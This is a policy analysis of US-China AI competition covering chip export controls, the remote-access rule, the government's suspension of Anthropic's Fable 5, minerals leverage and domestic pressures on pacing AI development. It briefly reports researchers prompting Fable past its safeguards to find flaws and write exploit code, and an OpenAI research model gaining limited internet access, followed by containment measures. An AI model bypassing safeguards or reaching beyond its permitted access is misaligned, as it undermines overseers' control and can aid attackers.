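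Trade talks then began to shape the controls. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklists to any company at least half-owned by listed firms. In November, after negotiations with China, it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of the H200 to China, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review.

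By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report covered in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). The approved total included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. According to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer, before BIS settled its conditions for the sales, Nvidia collected edits to those conditions from Alibaba and ByteDance and relayed the companies' position to US agencies. It is unclear whether BIS adopted any of the changes.

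### The remote-access rule of November 16, 2026

In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this covered renting out computing time. Data centres in Southeast Asia bought the chips and rented their capacity to Chinese firms. BIS now says that the 2023 rule already prohibited this.

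The new rule took effect on November 19. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, a measure of computing power).

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
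| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

Frontier training runs use many thousands of chips, so the rule covers clusters far too small for them. BIS adds up capacity across digitally linked data centres and counts access through intermediaries, which makes it harder to split a large order into small ones. The supplier must identify the data centre's customers and their owners. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew.

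The rule also covers chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that operators need permission to start selling restricted access, and that those already selling it have until February 17, 2027 to obtain permission. To curb smuggling, BIS now requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It may impose import restrictions or other penalties on countries that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to certify Chinese-designed chips as exempt.

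The largest gap is inside the United States. Because the rule governs exports, a Chinese company can still rent chips located in Virginia. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and that it supported a bill to extend its authority.

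Politics may matter more than either problem. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, but Commerce has to enforce it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November in a scandal involving a Megaspeed executive, but returned within two weeks after President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* therefore doubts that Commerce will fully use its new powers.

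### How short of compute is China?

*Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German investor article, reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China to have AI compute equal to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the institute attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to remote access and another fifth to smuggling. On those figures, Chinese developers rent the equivalent of roughly 390,000 H100s and use about 340,000 smuggled ones, so more than 40% of their compute has come from getting around the controls.

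Each licensed H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so together they would have equalled about half of China's entire stock. But China has in effect blocked their import to make companies use domestic chips, although Hindustan Times reports that many of the H200s are sitting in Hong Kong.

These estimates are uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that remote access provided more than a third of Chinese compute. In November, using a new estimation model, it put the share at about a fifth. It considers rented chips more important than that share suggests, because they sit in larger clusters and make up a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, supports this view. It found signs that four Chinese laboratories had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

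Chinese companies say they are short of compute. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, has told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models will slow down. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, thinks the company's compute deficit could worsen over the next two years. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the time between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Zhipu has delayed its GLM-5.5 model, perhaps into 2027.

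The new rule probably did not cause all of these delays. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, when existing data centres still had three months to apply for permission. American laboratories were also blocking distillation at the time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that losing distillation affects interim updates first, while losing rented compute affects the large training runs behind new flagship models. The effect of the rule should therefore become clearer during 2027. The Institute for Progress had expected China to add the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s that year, about half of it through remote access. If China lost that half and found no substitute, it would add the equivalent of about 650,000.

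Domestic factories cannot quickly fill the gap. According to Heffernan, CNAS estimated in September that 26% of the advanced chips made by SMIC, China's main chip foundry, were usable, compared with 90% at TSMC. SMIC therefore has to make about three and a half times as many chips as TSMC for each usable one. Memory is another constraint. CXMT has begun making HBM3, a type of memory that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

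### Do controls speed up substitution?

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee, Chhabra (2025) argues that export controls have "meaningfully constrained" Chinese AI and that policymakers should ask where China would be without them. The best American-designed chips were then about four times as capable as China's best, and American firms' output was probably about a hundred times as large. Chhabra was head of national security at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories. But President Xi Jinping also acknowledged in April 2025 that China lacked key core technologies for AI.

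Critics of the controls argue that they push China to build the chips it cannot buy. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that the controls encouraged China to compete where it needs less compute, through cheap open-weight models and rapid adoption in industry. Chinese regulators have told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

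China's response to the H200 suggests that selling it American chips would not stop its effort to develop its own. The H200 was much better than any chip Chinese factories could make in quantity, but when Washington offered it, Beijing kept it out to protect domestic suppliers. After three years of controls, Beijing also had good reason to distrust American supply, so its refusal does not show what it would have done if the controls had never existed.

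Export controls can slow China in the short term even if they push it to replace foreign chips with its own in the long term. Heffernan cites an Epoch AI forecast that Huawei will probably remain three to four years behind Nvidia for the rest of the decade. A slowdown of a year or two would fall within that period, so substitution is a weak objection to using controls to make a temporary slowdown possible. It is a stronger objection to a permanent policy, because a self-sufficient China would be much harder to restrict.

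### The order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

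The administration and Anthropic disagree about what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic maintained that the technique revealed only minor, known flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict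 access to an AI model.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day. In exchange Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for releases and to report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

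Export law fits a model's weights much better than it fits access to the model. Someone can send the weights abroad like a blueprint, but a customer who queries the model never receives them. The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has held that potential access to technology is not a release. The government could reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can similarly reconstruct a program's source code from the version customers run, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a release.

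A nationality test is also impractical for an online service. Customers can disguise their location, and an American can pass an answer to anyone, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out. The order probably deprived China of little. Anthropic already barred Chinese-owned companies, and in its own tests several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which Washington cannot control. The order instead hurt American and allied customers. Rhodium Group reports that the shutdown fed a backlash from industry and middle powers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Rhodium reports that open-weight models became more attractive partly because nobody can revoke access to them.

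The episode also showed that Washington can halt the deployment of a frontier model within hours. But it acted through a confidential letter about a disputed flaw, without a published standard for what makes a model too dangerous. The order did not limit the training of new models, so it was not a form of pacing.

### Critical minerals

China can retaliate because American industry depends on its minerals. In December 2024 it responded to new American chip rules by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, all of which have civilian and military uses. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36% of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China added controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and broadened them in October.

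Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea at the end of October. In November China suspended many of its restrictions for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in the trade war. If so, China's leverage limits how tightly the United States can restrict chip exports.

China also struggles to separate military from civilian use. It has suspended its ban on exporting critical minerals but still bans exports to American military users, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). But Chinese officials cannot easily tell whether gallium sent to a chip factory will end up in a radar or a phone. To reliably keep minerals from the American armed forces, China would have to restrict civilian buyers too, as the United States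 does with chips.

The remote-access rule strained the truce. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on November 17, but a week later it extended the suspension of the minerals ban by two months, to January 27, 2027. The truce and the pause on the wider rare-earth controls both expire on January 10. All three end before the February deadline for data centres, so China can see how strictly Washington is preparing to enforce the rule before deciding whether to retaliate.

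### A larger lead and less trust

ChinaTalk estimates that the remote-access rule, if Commerce enforces it, would extend the United States' lead over China by about six months. The lead is otherwise about seven months, so the rule would nearly double how long American laboratories could slow down, even if China did not join in. This gives anyone who expects no agreement with Beijing a strong reason to support controls.

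An agreement, however, requires China to believe that the United States would also hold back. The United States could be restricting China's chips to gain time for safety research or to keep China permanently behind, and Beijing cannot tell which from the controls alone. A Foreign Ministry spokesman called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The state-run paper also quoted a Chinese academic calling American policy "technological containment".

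American policy gives Beijing little reason to think otherwise, since nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large an American lead would be enough. The remote-access rule does not state how BIS will judge licence applications, so a Chinese laboratory cannot earn access by accepting safety limits.

Still, the controls have not ended contact between the US and Chinese governments. Three days after BIS released the rule, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for coordination against AI's safety risks, Global Times (2026) reports. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Talking commits neither side to much, so the meeting is only weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits while the controls remain.

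The United States could make its intentions clearer by offering to relax particular controls in return for limits it can verify. China would then gain something from restraint, and a shortage of chips would give it a reason to bargain. Dual use makes the offer risky, because chips released for civilian work could also serve the Chinese military, and Washington could not recall them if the deal collapsed. Renting out chips in data centres outside China would be a safer concession than exporting them, since the operator can cut off a customer who breaks the terms.

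## What drives the United States

A president who offered China chips in exchange for verified limits on AI development would have to accept limits on American companies too, and Donald Trump has rejected those. But the White House is only one of several bodies that influence how fast the United States develops AI. Private laboratories train the models, investors pay for the chips, the Pentagon buys AI systems, and Congress and the states can regulate the industry. Each has its own reasons to speed up or slow down development, many of them unrelated to China.

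### The administration's case for speed

*America's AI Action Plan*, the strategy the White House published in July 2025, likens the competition to the space race. It argues that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and gain both economic and military benefits. Dual use therefore strengthens the case for speed, because the same lead brings both kinds of benefit.

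Under the plan, agencies were to repeal rules that hinder AI, open federal land to data centres and shorten environmental reviews. They were also to consider limiting AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws. The armed forces were to adopt AI "aggressively" and secure priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. The White House conceded that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes the model hard to trust when lives are at stake. It proposed research on interpreting and controlling models, partly so that the military could use them for more demanding work.

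Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, 2026 that there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race, and suggested that the large American defence budget would not protect the country (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). A week later he told Congress that America needed more open models to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Releasing more open models could backfire, since Chinese developers could build on them too.

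Trump answered Amodei's essay on pacing the day after it appeared, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he called the fears a hoax. The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own* quotes his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He added that the government already has ample criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

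Trump also made an argument that does not depend on China. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. On this view, the industry's growth is valuable in itself, and a slowdown would damage it.

Other officials leave more room for cooperation. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports that Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the risks need attention. Bessent attacked AI "alarmism" in October but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). In May, he had said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, as Lawder reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful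 Models*. If he is right, the American lead makes talks possible, but a government can always use that reasoning to put off a deal until its lead is larger.

### Steps that restrain release

The same administration has repeatedly delayed or restricted new models. In spring 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. According to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware), the centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then, though it has no permanent legal basis.

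The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model pushed the White House towards an executive order, which divided the administration. Scott Bessent privately thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners, while some in the industry wanted 14 days (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology figures (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The version he signed on June 2 allows the government up to 30 days.

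The text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
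3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order can delay a release by some weeks, but it does not limit training, so a laboratory can work on the next model while officials test the last one. It also states explicitly that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed licensing without an existing legal power or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

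In practice the system may be less voluntary than the text suggests. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. A company that fears an order with a 90-minute deadline has good reason to cooperate, even if it might win in court months later.

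Officials finalised the framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress calls it voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Secrecy may protect the hacking tests, but it also makes the framework nearly useless as a signal to Beijing, which cannot tell whether Washington is restraining its companies or reserving their best models for itself.

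### Congress and the states

Leaders of both parties in Congress want some safeguards, but they disagree about speed. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, wants "some guardrails" that would preserve America's edge over China. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called in September for action to slow development. Superville and Tang note that neither offered concrete steps. The House then recessed on September 17 until after the November 3 elections. Trump could also veto any bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

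California and New York have gone further by passing laws on frontier models, and the laws' lead sponsors support pacing. The federal government is moving to limit state regulation. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, and the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. A state that imposes safety duties on a laboratory within its borders cannot negotiate a matching limit with China.

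### "Pacing the Frontier"

The laboratories' employees addressed their July statement to the federal government for much the same reason. The signatories note that leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and they see a real risk that capabilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control them. In their view, society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to control the pace of development across the whole frontier.

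The signatories ask Washington to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request sets no date, speed limit or trigger for using the tools, and it does not commit any signatory to slowing down.

The early signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment Anca Dragan and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Few if any came from xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mowshowitz reproduces Andrew Trask's count from the first evening, which is approximate because it uses LinkedIn's staff numbers.

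| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

On the same day, akrolsmir (2026) copied a list of 1,134 signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of whom withheld their names. By August 2 the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Most employees did not sign, though that does not mean they disagreed. The signatories' seniority is more informative than their number.

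Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. This makes the statement less independent of management than a staff petition usually is. OpenAI's endorsement was cautious, since it expected pacing to be needed only "at some point in the future". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the text badly understated the danger. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, supported the statement but also wanted mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition*).

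Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, suggested starting with only the United States and China. His colleague Jason Wolfe would first require American laboratories to disclose more about their training and their internal use of models. This would not need China's consent, and it would give Congress information for which it currently has to rely on the companies.

### The contest among laboratories

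Competition among American laboratories would push them to develop AI fast even without a foreign rival. A laboratory that falls behind can lose customers quickly, because they can switch to a better model without replacing much equipment. It may then have less revenue and investment to pay for the compute its next model needs, which can put it further behind. Automated research makes falling behind even more damaging.

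OpenAI has paused some of its AI development on its own. After the pause that followed the July break-ins, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on August 18, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now takes place without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

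The September pause lasted 11 days and ended with a repair to OpenAI's own systems. The company stayed at the frontier, since by December GPT-6.2 Astra was defeating the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. So a laboratory can stop briefly without falling behind, at least when the danger threatens the laboratory itself and engineers know what to fix. A pause to let safety research catch up would be harder, because it might last months and nobody could say in advance what would end it.

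### Antitrust law

If the laboratories slowed down together, none would lose ground to the others, but they could face antitrust claims. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements that fix prices or limit output, and a pact to delay better models would resemble a limit on output.

Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition was the danger. Private plaintiffs who win can also collect three times their losses, so a company has to consider lawsuits from its customers as well as the government.

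On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The plaintiffs will have to show that the leaders made an agreement and did not merely express the same opinion. Even a weak case may make company lawyers wary of the detailed talks that pacing would require.

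Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts featured in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help less than it seems to, because even if the Justice Department tells companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan, a customer can still sue.

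Under antitrust law, a company may slow development on its own. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has also protected competitors that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would limit competition. "Pacing the Frontier" is such a request. If Congress set the pace by law, companies that kept to it would be obeying the law, not colluding. Antitrust is therefore a serious obstacle to a private agreement but a minor one to a public limit, which Congress could write to avoid any conflict with antitrust law.

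### The case against the laboratories

Sacks, who now co-chairs a White House advisory council, thinks the laboratories need no help to slow down. On September 13 he told their leaders that if they did not want superintelligence, they could "agree not to build it", according to Superville and Tang. He supported any company that wanted to delay a frightening model, but accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. He added that companies face large liability claims if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also argued that companies can slow down on their own, according to CoinGape's *President Trump Says US Will Not Stifle AI Growth as Industry Expands*.

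Sacks is right that liability gives each company its own reason to be careful, and OpenAI's pauses show that companies can act alone. But his advice to "agree" is what the subscribers sued over five days later. It also ignores whether a company stops alone or with its rivals, which is what matters in a race.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismisses the risks as overblown. A slowdown would make buying Nvidia's chips less urgent, so the company's commercial interest matches his opinion, much as Anthropic's may favour pacing. Since either side's motives can be questioned, doing so does little to settle the disagreement.

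Meta is divided. Its chief scientist and its alignment director, Summer Yue, signed the July statement, but The Straits Times lists the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft as backers of Amodei's proposal, and not Meta. Supporters of open weights have a further objection, and in a separate open letter before the July statement they defended their approach as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic did not sign the letter but replied that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. Any pacing scheme would have to decide whether developers may publish weights near the limit, since nobody could withdraw them if the limit later fell. Companies that give their models away therefore have more to fear from pacing than those that sell access.

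### Military demand

The Pentagon is a major AI customer that rejects suppliers' limits on how it uses their models. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which a federal judge later called "Orwellian". Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across the government. The administration proposed contract terms that would give it similar freedom in how it uses all the AI tools it buys, according to Mondaq.

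The courts have since split over the designations. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court ruled 2–1 that a parallel designation under a different law could stand. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

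The dispute is about how models are used, but the majority's reasoning could also affect the pace of development. A company that can restrict, update or withdraw its model can enforce a safety limit, and the Pentagon may see that same power as a threat to its supply. Defence customers will therefore prefer suppliers that give up control after delivery. A law limiting the pace of development could exempt the military to avoid this conflict. But for general-purpose models, the exemption would let developers continue work on the most capable systems under a military label, and a foreign rival would assume that they had.

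### The cost of idle capital

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total of up to $740 billion, not all of it for AI, compares with about $410 billion in 2025. According to Bloomberg figures reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), the four companies and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, including leases of up to 30 years, and Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than they bring in.

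Commitments of this kind make waiting more expensive. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 6% to buy equipment that lasts five years. Each year, the equipment loses $20 billion in value and the company pays $6 billion in interest, whether or not the chips are running. An 11-day halt would waste about $780 million, and a six-month halt $13 billion.

The example exaggerates the cost of pacing, because a company that trains less can use many of the same chips to serve customers. A limit on training but not deployment would do much less financial damage than a full stop. Investors may still react badly, since they bought shares expecting better models. The Nasdaq fell more than 1% after Amodei's essay, but oil reached $110 a barrel at the same time, so the fall is poor evidence of what a slowdown would do.

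The wider economy also has something to lose. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% counting the accompanying rise in share prices. The gains are modest partly because most of the money buys imports. A sudden fall in share prices or a wave of defaults could do more harm. In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Bessent had played down any "systemic" danger a month earlier, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*. A government that wanted to pace AI would do less financial damage if it announced limits before companies borrowed.

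Share offerings add another set of owners who want growth. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, with a structure that gives ordinary shareholders almost no control. A trust whose members may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board, and a company of the seven founders holds 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Shareholders could not easily vote out managers who slowed development, but they could sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for chips and harder to pay staff in shares.

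### Voters and data centres

Public opinion pushes towards restraint, though mostly for local reasons. *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that nearly half of respondents to a Gallup poll in March 2026 "strongly" opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area. Critics in both parties complain about lost farmland, water use and rising electricity bills. The poll does not show how many voters would accept slower progress in AI.

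*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), by ChinaTechNews.com's staff, reports that state legislators are introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro ordered developers seeking state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment, and to win local approval first. Trump warned in August that the backlash could give China the advantage.

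Local opposition could slow the growth of compute without any agreement on AI safety. It would be a clumsy form of pacing, because it restricts companies that need new sites, regardless of how dangerous their models are. It could also push construction abroad, where American regulators have less control. Because of this opposition, a candidate who supports limits on AI companies may now gain more votes than one who promises to beat China.

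### Pressures with and without China

If China accepted a verifiable limit, the administration would lose its main argument for speed. Johnson's worry about losing the American edge and some of the military demand would also weaken. Bessent's fear of Chinese dominance is a reason not to slow down alone, but an agreement that also restrained China would largely address it.

Even without competition from China, American laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic would still want to beat each other. Companies would still owe interest on their data centres, and antitrust law would still discourage a private agreement to slow down. Trump could still object that regulation would damage a valuable industry. The Pentagon would still want models without supplier restrictions, for use against other adversaries such as Iran. Opposition to data centres, which adds pressure to slow development, would also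 remain, because electricity bills do not depend on what China does.

An agreement with China to slow AI development would need a domestic law or licence to bind American companies. Congress could pass such a law before any agreement and let its limit on development lapse if the American lead over China fell below a fixed number of months. The laboratories could then slow down together without breaking antitrust law, and Washington would have a working limit to offer Beijing.

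## What drives China

A working American limit on AI development would give the United States something to offer China, but Chinese leaders would judge the offer by their own plans. They expect the same AI models to raise factory output, modernise the army and help the Communist Party stay in control. China is also behind the United States in AI, so a slowdown would affect the two countries differently.

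### Growth and political control

The Chinese government sets its priorities in five-year plans. The latest, released in March 2026, is available in English in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one.

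China's main programme, "AI Plus", aims to expand the use of AI in science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), set the programme's targets in August 2025. They measure how widely people use AI rather than how capable the best model is. AI agents and a new generation of smart devices should reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

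The five-year plan's examples are similarly practical, including running the power grid, breeding crops, diagnosing patients in local clinics, and using robots where work is dangerous or workers are scarce. The planners admit that domestic demand is sluggish and that demographic change is creating new problems. As the population ages, growth depends more on output per worker, which officials hope AI will raise. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, Xi (2026) valued the core industries of China's "smart economy" at at least 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion).

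Political control is a separate aim. The plan puts "political security" at the top of the national security agenda. The term means protecting state power, the political system and the official ideology. The State Council wants to use AI for public-security warnings and for managing the internet. Public chatbots must uphold "core socialist values" under rules in force since August 2023.

The Party also fears what others could do with AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, accused "hostile forces" of using it to wage a propaganda war that threatens the political system, according to TVN24's Polish news report *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*. Chen named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cyber threats.

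The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against attack, according to a translators' note on the State Council's text. An official who promises *anquan* AI might mean a model that stays under human control, a network that resists hackers or a chatbot that doesn't undermine the Party. Negotiators could agree on "AI safety" and later find that they had meant different things.

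### General AI or everyday use?

China's five-year plan gives little space to building the most powerful AI systems, although American officials usually describe China as racing to do so. Its closest reference is a promise of "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in a sentence that also covers agents and robots. The writer Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina collection that the government's work report for 2026 does not mention general AI. She adds that the Chinese term for it refers to AI with many uses, whereas American definitions emphasise human-like intelligence. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese business magazine, calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", although Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 top-ranked language models at the time.

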